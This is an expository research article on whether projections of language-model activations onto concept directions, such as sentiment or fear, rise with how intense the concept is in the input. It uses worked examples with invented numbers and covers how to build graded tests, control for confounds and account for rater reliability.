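# Do Projections onto Concept Directions Rise with the Intensity of the Concept in the Input?

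## What does it mean to project an activation onto a concept direction?

Projecting an activation onto a concept direction produces a single number for where a text stands on a concept such as positive sentiment, fear or harmfulness. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, finds the direction along which a language model's activations (its internal numbers) differ between the two groups, and measures how far a new text's activation lies along that direction. Researchers use the result to study what a model represents and to monitor models in operation. The procedure does not guarantee that the number rises with the concept's intensity, though many researchers treat it as an amount and so expect a terrifying text to score higher on fear than a mildly worrying one.

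### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this with the word "bank", which enters the model with the same general-purpose numbers in every sentence. Components called attention heads then bring in information from earlier tokens. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came before, the numbers for "bank" shift towards the riverbank sense.

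An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, typically several thousand of them. Each layer has its own activation space, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes, so a direction found at layer 10 need not mean anything at layer 20. The list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. The arithmetic is the same in thousands of dimensions as in two.

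A model produces an activation for each token at each layer, so representing a text with a single activation requires choosing a layer and a way to handle the tokens. Some researchers use the last token, where the model has processed everything before it, while others average over all the tokens. These two methods can give different projections for the same text.

### How researchers make a concept direction

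Projecting an activation onto a concept direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025 and found that not all of them used it in the same sense.

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Take the average activation μ₊ over texts with the concept and the average μ₋ over contrasting texts, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

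v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individual texts, but any systematic difference between the two groups remains, so researchers try to match the groups on everything except the concept.

In an influential variant, described in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a template that asked the model to consider "the amount of" the concept in it, and recorded the activation at the template's last token. They grouped the texts into pairs, usually 5 to 128 of them, subtracted one activation from the other within each pair, and normalised the differences. They then took the first principal component of these differences, which is the line along which they spread out most, and used labels to decide which end stood for more of the concept. They also found that shuffling the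 order within pairs helped. Principal component analysis ordinarily subtracts the average first, so if every difference ran from negative to positive, that step would remove the shared difference the researchers wanted to find. Normalising is a drawback for studying degree, because a pair of texts whose activations lie far apart counts no more than a pair whose activations lie close together.

Difference of means is now commonly used at large scale. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write about two million short stories in matched pairs, then extracted directions for 1,036 concepts, each with a named opposite. They treat the pair as the unit because contrasting "honesty" with different opposites can give different directions. With only eight stories per side, the directions separated unseen stories well, scoring a story with the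 concept above one with its opposite 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Yet two directions built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical. At 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9. Separating two groups therefore takes far fewer stories than estimating a direction reliably, and measuring a concept's intensity depends on the direction.

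### Projection, cosine similarity and probe score

The projection of an activation h onto a direction v of length one is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

projection = h · v

Cosine similarity divides this by the length of the activation, which leaves only the angle between the two arrows:

cosine similarity = (h · v) / ‖h‖

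A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from activations. The usual linear kind has a list of weights w and an offset b, and gives

score = w · h + b, probability = σ(score)

where σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing w by its own length turns the probe into a concept direction like any other. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, use both difference of means and probes of this kind as baselines.

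An example with invented numbers shows how the readings differ. Suppose activations have two entries, and two terrible reviews give (1, 2) and (3, 0) while two wonderful ones give (7, 10) and (9, 8). The averages are (2, 1) and (8, 9). Their difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). A mildly positive review with activation (8, 6) has a projection of 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.6. The midpoint between the two averages is (5, 5), and the last two columns repeat the readings with that point subtracted from every activation.

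| Review | Activation | Projection | Cosine | Projection from midpoint | Cosine from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible, first | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.98 | −4.8 | −0.96 |
| Terrible, second | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 0.60 | −5.2 | −0.97 |
| Mildly positive | (8, 6) | 9.6 | 0.96 | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| Wonderful, first | (7, 10) | 12.2 | 1.00 | 5.2 | 0.97 |
| Wonderful, second | (9, 8) | 11.8 | 0.98 | 4.8 | 0.96 |

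The projection of 9.6 means little until we compare it with the terrible average of 2 and the wonderful average of 12. It lies 76% of the way from the first to the second, which is about where we would hope to find a mildly positive review. It falls there only because the numbers are invented.

An activation's length affects its projection but not its cosine with the concept direction. Doubling the mildly positive activation to (16, 12) raises its projection to 19.2, well above those of both wonderful reviews, but leaves its cosine at 0.96. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that activation lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary far more in Gemma. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that length also grows with model size, so a projection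 of 10 in a small model isn't directly comparable to a projection of 10 in a large one.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether an activation's length carries information about the concept. They trained probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the length alone, across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The probes on scaled activations did about as well as those on raw ones, and the probes on length alone did little better than guessing. These results support using the cosine to tell classes apart. But the probes had only two classes to predict, so the results don't show whether length is related to how intense a text is.

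The other difference is the zero point. Activations do not cluster around the origin. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes them as the sum of a component that all words share and one specific to the word, so it subtracts the shared part. A projection of zero therefore does not mean "no sentiment", and a positive projection need not mean positive sentiment, since both terrible reviews in the example have one. Karlekar and colleagues define the reading as (h − r) · v, where r is a fixed reference point (they write it as b). Changing r shifts every projection by the same amount, which preserves their order, but it can change the order of cosines. In the example, the first terrible review has a higher cosine than the mildly positive one when measured from the origin, but a far lower one when measured from the midpoint.

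Training sets a probe's zero at the point where the two classes are equally likely. Suppose a probe trained on the reviews had weights (1.2, 1.6) and offset −14. The mildly positive review would score 5.2 and the wonderful average 10. Converted to probabilities, these scores become 0.994 and 0.99995. Anyone who looks only at the probabilities will see two near-certain positives and miss the difference in degree between the scores.

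### Having a direction and measuring degree

Two claims often appear together in this literature. The first is that a concept has a direction, meaning that texts with the concept lie further along some line than texts without it. The second is that distance along the line measures how much of the concept a text contains. The second claim is much stronger because it concerns the order, and perhaps the spacing, of all the texts that contain the concept to intermediate degrees.

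Under Lee and colleagues' definition, anyone claiming that a feature is linearly represented must specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, along with a target to predict and a measure of error. If the target is a yes/no label and the error is the share of wrong answers, a low error supports the claim about presence. The claim about degree requires a graded target, and the same vector can pass one test and fail the other.

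Some theoretical accounts of linear representation include degree. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed that one mark of a linear representation is "intensity as scaling", meaning that a stronger instance of a feature is represented by a longer vector in the same direction. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover the intensity, up to some noise, but was not confident that this belonged in the definition. Even where the requirement holds, this intensity is internal to the model and need not match what a human reader would call degree. Beckmann and Queloz caution that the size of a projection should not always be taken as the amount of a property in the input. For gradable properties such as loudness or redness, they expect the two to correspond. For things that do not come in degrees, such as whether a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge,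 they take the size to reflect how much evidence the text provides or how prominent the thing is in it.

In practice, researchers are often less careful. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an automated tool that builds a difference-of-means direction from 25 sentence pairs. According to the tool's instructions, the sign of the score gives the side of the concept and the magnitude gives "how strongly", but the sentence pairs contain only two levels. Scherbakov and colleagues write that projection measures how active a concept is, but they check their directions by retrieving the highest-scoring passages and asking a language model whether these clearly express the concept, which is good evidence only of presence. Zou and colleagues came closer to testing degree. They built pairs of events in which one was riskier than the other, and the riskier event scored higher on their direction in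 90.7% of pairs. This tests more than presence, but it shows little about how the projection changes from one level to the next.

### The shapes a response can take

Suppose a researcher has reviews at five levels, from terrible to wonderful, and averages the projections at each level. The rows below are invented. Each starts at 2 and ends at 12, as in the worked example.

| Response | Terrible | Poor | Mixed | Good | Wonderful |
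|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Compression | 2 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 11 | 12 |
| Step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Rise then fall | 2 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 12 |

The straight line and the compressed curve are both graded responses because the projection keeps rising, although under compression each further level adds less. In the step response, the projection jumps once, where the review starts to count as positive, and is flat on either side. In the last row, good reviews score higher than wonderful ones. This can happen if activations follow a curve. For example, Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle, and the projection onto any single direction across a circle rises and then falls as you move around it.

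A study that compares only terrible and wonderful reviews cannot distinguish these four rows. In every row the two averages differ by 10, and if individual reviews fall close to their group's average, classification is near-perfect. Distinguishing the shapes requires data from the levels in between and statistics that are sensitive to shape.

Interpreting a difference between two projections requires knowing how the projection changes with intensity. If it compresses high intensities, a rise from 11 to 12 reflects as large a change in the reviews as a rise from 2 to 6.5. It also requires knowing how noisy the readings are. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026), who works with single neurons rather than directions, argues that a reading counts as a measurement only if it comes with a declared population of inputs, a unit based on how much the reading varies when the inputs are redrawn,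 and checks that the number reflects the model rather than the choice of texts. Comparisons between training checkpoints also require a smallest detectable change, and few projections in use meet all these requirements.

The same problem affects alarm thresholds. If an operator only wants to know whether a concept is present, a step works well, since any threshold between 2 and 12 will do. But suppose the five levels stood for the severity of harmful requests, and the alarm should sound only at the top one. With a straight line, a threshold of 11 works. With compression, the threshold has to fit between 11 and 12, and ordinary scatter may be larger than that gap. With a step, no threshold separates the most severe requests from the level below. And if the response rises and then falls, an operator who sets the threshold at 14 because severe requests score 15 will miss the worst requests.

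## Why would a direction built from two extremes order the cases between them?

Difference of means uses only the two extreme groups, so any order among the milder texts has to come from the model's activations. The method itself guarantees just one thing, which is that the averages of the two training groups project to different places:

μ₊ · v − μ₋ · v = (μ₊ − μ₋) · v = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever the averages differ at all, whatever the labels mean. If a researcher split the reviews into two piles at random, the piles' averages would still differ slightly, and a direction drawn between them would separate those averages. Researchers therefore check a direction on texts that they did not use to build it.

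### Where the mild cases can fall

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) build their direction using only sentences that human raters placed at least one standard deviation above the average (positive) or below it (negative). They then use the direction to give every sentence a continuous score, including those in between.

To see what the method leaves free, take the invented reviews from the previous section, with averages (2, 1) for terrible and (8, 9) for wonderful. Now add a group of mildly positive reviews with average activation m. Wherever m lies, we can write it as

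m = μ₋ + t(μ₊ − μ₋) + r

where t is the share of the way from terrible to wonderful, and r is whatever part of m lies at right angles to the direction. The mild group's projection is then 2 + 10t. Nothing in the construction restricts t, because the mild reviews had no part in it.

| Mild group's average | Projection | Share of the way (t) | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
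| (9, 2) | 7 | 0.5 | 5 |
| (12, 6) | 12 | 1 | 5 |

In the top row, the mild group projects at the midpoint, as we would hope. It also projects there in the middle row, although the mild reviews lie well off the line between the extremes (Lyngbaek and colleagues found neutral sentences somewhat off the line too). In the bottom row, the mild group projects level with the wonderful reviews. The model still separates these two groups, whose averages are 5 units apart, but the whole difference is at right angles to v and so doesn't affect the projection. All three rows have the same direction, with the same accuracy at separating terrible from wonderful.

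### The case for expecting degree

Many researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in a form that already predicts that projections will track the degree of a concept. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes the projection as "monotonically related to the presence of the property", meaning that it only rises or only falls as the property becomes more present. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) scores new inputs by a similar rule, under which an input that points further along the direction exhibits more of the concept.

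But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", and some versions don't concern magnitude. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. A feature that is simply on or off along its direction would satisfy both. Olah's "intensity as scaling" does concern magnitude, but in Olah's account related features can also form a curve, with a separate ray for each point, and moving between points changes the activation's angle rather than its length. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread of how a model decides where to break lines of text similarly describes position as angular movement along a curve. If a model stored degrees of fear that way, a single direction might not put them in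 order.

A more substantial argument comes from training. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns a distinction only if it helps predict the next token. The strength of a feeling often helps. A review that calls a meal "fine" is likely to end in three stars, and one that calls it the best of the writer's life is likely to end in five. In a story, an uneasy character checks the lock, while a terrified one runs. A model that represented only whether a feeling was positive or negative would predict such continuations less accurately than one that also represented its strength.

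This is a good reason to expect information about degree somewhere in the activations, but a weaker reason to expect it on the line between the extremes. Suppose a model stored sentiment as two separate quantities, one for whether the feeling is positive or negative and one for its strength. Wonderful and terrible reviews would have about the same strength, so subtracting one average from the other would cancel the strength. The resulting direction would carry only the sign, and the projection would jump from one level to another instead of rising gradually, even though the activations also encoded degree.

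A probe trained on graded labels avoids this cancellation because it can use any direction that predicts the labels. A good fit would still not show that the model organises its activations around degree. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated this problem with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a paper mainly about vision models. They fed two continuous quantities through a small network and tried to recover them with a linear probe. The probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, provided the network had about 100 units or more. In the reverse test, the two quantities linearly explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations, compared with 99% in a network of 1,024 units trained with a penalty on large weights. The random network placed the inputs on a curved, saddle-shaped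 surface. A direction drawn between two groups at the corners of such a surface can tilt into the curve, while a probe fitted to all the graded values can avoid that tilt.

### Certainty instead of intensity

A projection could also rise because the evidence for the concept becomes clearer. A mild review would then score low because it is hard to classify.

Suppose the activations of terrible and wonderful reviews each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The two have different averages, μ₋ and μ₊, but the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the activations scatter in each direction. Suppose also that both kinds of review are equally common. The probability density at an activation h is proportional to exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), with the same constant for both classes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that h came from a wonderful review is the logarithm of the ratio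 between the two densities:

log-odds = ½ (h − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₋) − ½ (h − μ₊)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₊)

When we multiply this out, the term ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The rest is linear in h:

log-odds = w · h + b

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

b = −½ (μ₊ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ₊ − μ₋ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ₋)

If the scatter is the same in every direction, with variance s², then Σ⁻¹ just divides by s². In that case w points along the difference of means, and the log-odds is the projection on a different scale:

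log-odds = (‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / s²) × (projection − projection of the midpoint)

For the invented reviews, the distance between the averages is 10 and the midpoint projects to 7. With s² = 5, the log-odds is 2 × (projection − 7), which is the probe with weights (1.2, 1.6) and offset −14 from the previous section. The derivation uses two classes and no measure of intensity. The mildly positive review scores below the wonderful average because activations like its are less typical of wonderful reviews relative to terrible ones.

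Real activations scatter more in some directions than in others, so the Σ⁻¹ correction can matter a good deal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared three ways of finding a direction that predicts which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) at each method's best layer was 0.81 for plain difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression, and 0.97 for difference of means with the covariance correction. The three directions were geometrically distinct. An uncorrected projection may therefore be only a rough guide to the log-odds.

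The certainty discussed so far is that of an outside observer who guesses the class from the activation. Several theoretical results connect activations to the model's own probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They prove that, given that the next word is one of the two, the model's log-odds between them are proportional to the dot product of its activation with a fixed concept direction. The direction is the same for every such pair, but the constant of proportionality can differ, so equal projections can correspond to different levels of certainty for different pairs.

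In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why such directions arise. They treat concepts as hidden yes/no variables, such as positive versus negative sentiment, and prove that next-token training favours linear representations of them. By their definition, changing a concept from no to yes must always move the vector in the same direction, but the size of the move can vary. Their result therefore supports the existence of a direction but implies nothing about distance along it. Lee and colleagues add that the proofs in both papers apply only to a model's last layer, whereas studies of sentiment tend to find that probes work best in the middle layers.

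Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer the most direct support for the certainty explanation. They show that, under certain assumptions, a model's representation of a text is approximately a weighted sum of the log probabilities of different concepts given that text. But one assumption is that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. The approximation is therefore least justified for ambiguous texts, and the certainty explanation relies on mild texts being ambiguous. The theorem also allows a concept to have more than two values. If sentiment had five levels, for example, a model could be certain that a review was mildly positive. The theorem doesn't determine where such a review would fall between the two extremes.

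### A test that separates certainty from intensity

In ordinary collections of text, certainty and intensity rise together, because rave reviews are usually also clearly positive. Restricting the test to clear cases doesn't separate the two. Log-odds have no upper limit, so greater certainty could still explain why wonderful reviews score higher than good ones.

Texts that are clearly positive but mild, or extreme but ambiguous, would help separate the effect of clarity from that of intensity. "A pleasant film, and I'm glad I saw it" is clearly positive but mild. "Oh, the greatest film ever made. I wept" is extreme, but some readers will take it as sarcasm. Suppose raters first judge whether each text is positive or negative, then rate it from 0 (terrible) to 10 (wonderful). The figures below are invented. They assume that a mild text gets a 6 from raters who read it as positive and a 4 from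 the others, and that an extreme text gets a 10 or a 0.

| Text | Raters who call it positive | Log-odds of positive | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and mild | 99% | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Ambiguous and mild | 80% | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Ambiguous and extreme | 80% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Clear and extreme | 99% | 4.6 | 9.9 |

The clear, mild text should score above the ambiguous, extreme one if the projection follows certainty, and below it if the projection follows intensity. The ambiguous text must still lean toward one extreme, because a text that half the raters called wonderful and half called terrible would average 5 and score in the middle under either explanation.

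The test would need many texts of each kind, since sarcasm has a distinctive style that might shift the projection. It would also need the model to classify each text, because a sentence that divides human readers may not be ambiguous to the model. The projection might depend on both certainty and average rating, and a regression on the two could estimate how much each contributes.

### Many weak tokens or a few strong ones

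When researchers average over tokens, a higher projection can also mean that more of the tokens carry the concept. Suppose a text has n tokens, of which k carry the concept with a projection of a each, while the rest have a background projection of c. The average is

mean projection = c + (k/n)(a − c)

The share of tokens is multiplied by their strength, so raising either has the same effect. The table shows three invented reviews with a background of zero.

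| Review | Tokens | Tokens with the concept | Projection of each | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and ecstatic | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Full of mild praise | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Longer and ecstatic | 20 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The brief, ecstatic review and the one full of mild praise have the same mean projection, though most readers would call the ecstatic one more intense. Adding ten neutral tokens to the ecstatic review halves its mean without weakening its praise. Researchers can detect this by keeping the length fixed and reporting the highest token projection and the number of high-scoring tokens alongside the mean. Reading only the last token does not fully avoid the problem, because attention heads pass forward a weighted average from earlier tokens and the same trade-off can arise inside the model.

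Ratings can also mix frequency and strength. When Anthropic had its model Claude rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to a passage, it told Claude to consider both how often the passage mentioned the concept and how central it was. A projection that matched those ratings could reflect either.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how concept signals are distributed over tokens in text and images. They used datasets in which people had marked the parts of each input that contained a concept, and compared the projections of those tokens with those of tokens from inputs without it. In a dataset of images of surfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the marked tokens scored higher than 98% of the unmarked ones. Yet most images containing a concept had at least one token that scored that high. Goldberg and colleagues call the highest-scoring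 tokens SuperActivators.

They then tested whether these tokens were enough to detect a concept, using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions, the highest token score gave an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the mean over tokens and 0.21 for the last token. On COCO, a collection of photographs, the highest score gave 0.83 and the mean 0.67. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of the marked tokens exceeded, because lower thresholds let in too much noise.

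Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention heads that attend to a concept direction and write more of it back. In their simplified model, every layer multiplies the gap between two tokens' projections by a factor greater than one, and the factor can be larger among tokens that already score high. At a factor of 1.1 per layer, a gap grows about 2.6 times over ten layers, while at 1.2 it grows about 6.2 times. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the high-scoring tokens shrink. If real models behave this way, equal increases in a concept's intensity in a text need not produce equal increases in the text's highest token score.

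These results are a strong reason to distrust the mean as a detector of whether a concept is present. They don't show that the highest score is a better measure of degree, since the labels recorded only presence or absence. Text length can also affect the highest score, because a longer text has more tokens that might score high by chance.

The pattern was weaker for concepts that the researchers took from sparse autoencoders, where detection worked about equally well at every threshold they tried. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses such features to analyse open-ended survey answers. Carlson advises against treating a feature's activation, which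 is usually a positive number, as an amount by default, because its magnitude is not yet well understood. Carlson instead gives a feature the value 1 if it is active on any token of an answer and 0 otherwise. A researcher can then test whether an experiment made people more likely to express worry, but not whether it made them more worried, because an answer with one uneasy phrase and an answer full of panic both receive a 1.

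## How is a graded test built and scored?

A graded test uses inputs whose order of intensity the researcher knows in advance and checks whether their projections rise from each level to the next. The inputs should differ as little as possible in anything but intensity, and the scoring should use a statistic on which an on/off detector would score poorly.

### Where graded inputs come from

Templates in which only a number changes give the closest control over wording. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number [N] is a quantity" and averaged the activations over the sentences. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar template for emotions, in which someone reports taking a dose of painkiller that ranges from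 safe to dangerous. Templates need no raters, and they keep the topic the same and the length nearly the same at every level. But the number changes along with the intensity, so a projection that rises with the dose may follow the number rather than the danger. A second template in which a larger number means less danger, such as one that gives the distance to an approaching fire, helps to separate the two. Cacioli also found that activations for equal quantities in different units were less alike than activations for different quantities in the same unit, so a scale that runs from seconds to hours may contain jumps unrelated to duration.

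Adjective scales such as "good, great, wonderful" use words whose order most speakers agree on. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) took 185 such scales from three existing datasets. They built a difference-of-means direction from the mildest and most extreme adjectives in one dataset and used it to rank the adjectives in another. They gave the model all the words of a scale together, in ten random orders, so that the model could not infer the ranking from position. The strength of this design is that one direction has to order many unrelated scales, including the words in the middle. But each scale has only a handful of words, which also differ in how common and formal they are.

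Lengthening a scale with adverbs such as "fairly" and "very" can create steps too small for readers to notice reliably. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, found that such adverbs moved a phrase's sentiment by only about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. They estimated that the smallest difference readers reliably notice is 0.069. For 35% of the phrases that combined an adverb with a positive word, the adverb's effect was smaller than that, so a projection that stays flat across such phrases may be correct.

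Researchers can use ordinary text if people rate it, as Lyngbaek and colleagues did with EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 sentences from letters, news, fiction and other sources. But people use rating scales inconsistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had workers rate 180 words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale. The workers changed their rating in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. Raters may also favour one part of the scale, often the middle.

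A language model can write texts at requested levels from 1 to 5, which is cheap and works for almost any concept. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used this method to generate instructions for chatbots to express a trait at a given level. Because the levels are only those the researchers requested, readers might not place a "level 3" text halfway between levels 1 and 5. The model may also mark the levels with stock words such as "slightly" and "extremely".

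Which model writes the texts also matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two models write stories about 171 emotions and built a direction for each emotion from each model's stories. They compared the second main axis of variation among these directions with human ratings of arousal. The correlation reached 0.45 with one model's stories but no more than 0.21 with the other's, and the gap appeared in both models whose activations they read. The stories were not graded by intensity, but the result suggests that some models write stories with clearer signs of arousal than others.

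The last approach is to ask people which of two texts is stronger. People don't have to agree on what a 7 means, and they can make finer distinctions than a fixed scale allows. But comparing every pair takes many judgments, because N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The 3,207 words and phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study would form more than five million.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets most of the information from pairwise comparison at a much lower cost. A judge sees four texts and picks the one with the most of the concept and the one with the least. If A is the most intense and D the least, we know that A exceeds B, C and D, and that B and C exceed D. Two choices have settled five of the six pairs, and only the order of B and C remains open. Each text appears in several sets of four, and its score is

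score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times judged

Suppose a text appears in eight sets and ten people judge each set. If they choose it 36 times as the most intense and 4 times as the least, its score is (36 − 4)/80 = 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with rating scales on all 3,207 terms, using the same number of judgements for both methods. They repeatedly split each method's judgements into two random halves and correlated the resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95. The method also works for longer texts, such as the whole tweets in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017). *You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses a language model instead of people to make the choices.

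A text's score depends on the other texts in the collection. A collection of only mild complaints would still spread out across the scale, and a score of zero means only that judges chose a text as the most intense as often as they chose it as the least intense. To find where the concept begins, a researcher has to ask a separate yes/no question about each text.

### Confounds and controls

Intense texts usually differ from mild ones in other ways, and any of these confounds could produce a rising projection.

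| Confound | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Furious complaints run longer than mild ones | Fix the number of tokens, or include it in a regression |
| Topic | Severe cases concern war and mild ones concern queues | Write every level about every topic |
| Strong words | "Terrifying" raises the reading by itself | Convey intensity through events, and compare with a score based on words alone |
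| Punctuation | Intense texts end in exclamation marks | End every text with the same mark |
| Negation | "Not terrible" pairs a strong word with a mild meaning | Include negated phrases and have people judge each phrase whole |

Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and that scores became stable only when the prompts were complete, properly punctuated sentences. They read the activation of the final token, which is often a punctuation mark, so this method is especially sensitive to differences in how texts end.

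To control for topic, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, 2026) wrote opposing and neutral sentences about each of 24 topics per concept. They fitted sets of directions to the opposing sentences and compared them with sets fitted to equal numbers of neutral ones. For sentiment and politics, the directions from the opposing sentences captured more of the concept in all 40 settings tested, so shared topics could not explain the result. Sofroniew and colleagues instead identified the main axes along which activations vary across emotionally neutral texts, enough to account for half of the variation, and removed these axes from their emotion directions.

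Negation is a useful test because it shifts human sentiment ratings without simply reversing them or setting them to zero. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that a negator lowered the score of a positive word by 0.93 on average and raised that of a negative word by 0.79. A positive word at 0.7 would therefore end up near −0.2 when negated. A projection that depended only on the word itself would leave the phrase near 0.7, and one that only changed the sign would put it at −0.7. The effect also varied by negator, with "will not be" shifting scores by 0.41 more than "never".

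Strong words are the hardest confound to remove. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected about 20,600 medical claims in four grades of supporting evidence and trained linear probes to read the grade from the activations of 22 models. The probe's score rose with the grade in every model, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.37. The correlation persisted after Tayebi Arasteh controlled for the length of the claim, the number of hedging words and the rarity of the vocabulary. But a classifier that saw only counts of words and letter sequences separated each grade from the rest better than the probes did, scoring 78.9 against 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Once Tayebi Arasteh controlled for this classifier's score, the correlation between probe and grade fell to 0.11. With only the first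 three controls, one would have concluded that the models represented the strength of evidence. The probes also dropped to chance when tested on claims graded under a different system.

A word-based control can be too strict for other concepts. Writers express fear partly through words like "dread", so removing everything that vocabulary can predict also removes some of the intensity. A projection that does no better than word counts may still rise with intensity, but there is little evidence that it reflects more than vocabulary.

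Regression can control for several confounds at once. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a projection predicted how much money a model would wager, which is a measure of behaviour rather than intensity. Without controls for prompt type, an increase of one standard deviation in the projection was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher. With those controls, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, the difference in projection was almost uncorrelated with the difference in wager (correlation 0.07).

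### How rater disagreement caps the correlation

Even a projection that followed intensity perfectly would not correlate perfectly with human ratings, because the ratings contain error. The attenuation formula, which goes back to Charles Spearman, gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of projection × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the texts rather than random error. Even if a projection has no random error and would correlate perfectly with error-free ratings, its correlation with the actual ratings can't be expected to exceed the square root of their reliability.

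For 83 positive phrases that contain a negator, such as "nothing wrong", Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that the two halves of the judgements correlated at 0.17 for rating scales and 0.79 for best-worst scaling. The full set of judgements is more reliable than either half, and the usual correction, 2r/(1 + r), raises these values to 0.29 and 0.88. Their square roots cap the observable correlation at 0.54 and 0.94. If a projection had a true correlation of 0.8 with the sentiment of these phrases, we would expect to observe about 0.43 against the ratings and 0.75 against the best-worst scores. These figures are approximate because Kiritchenko and Mohammad report rank correlations, and they assume that the errors in the projection and the ratings are unrelated. If exclamation marks distort the ratings and the projection in the same way, the observed correlation can exceed the cap.

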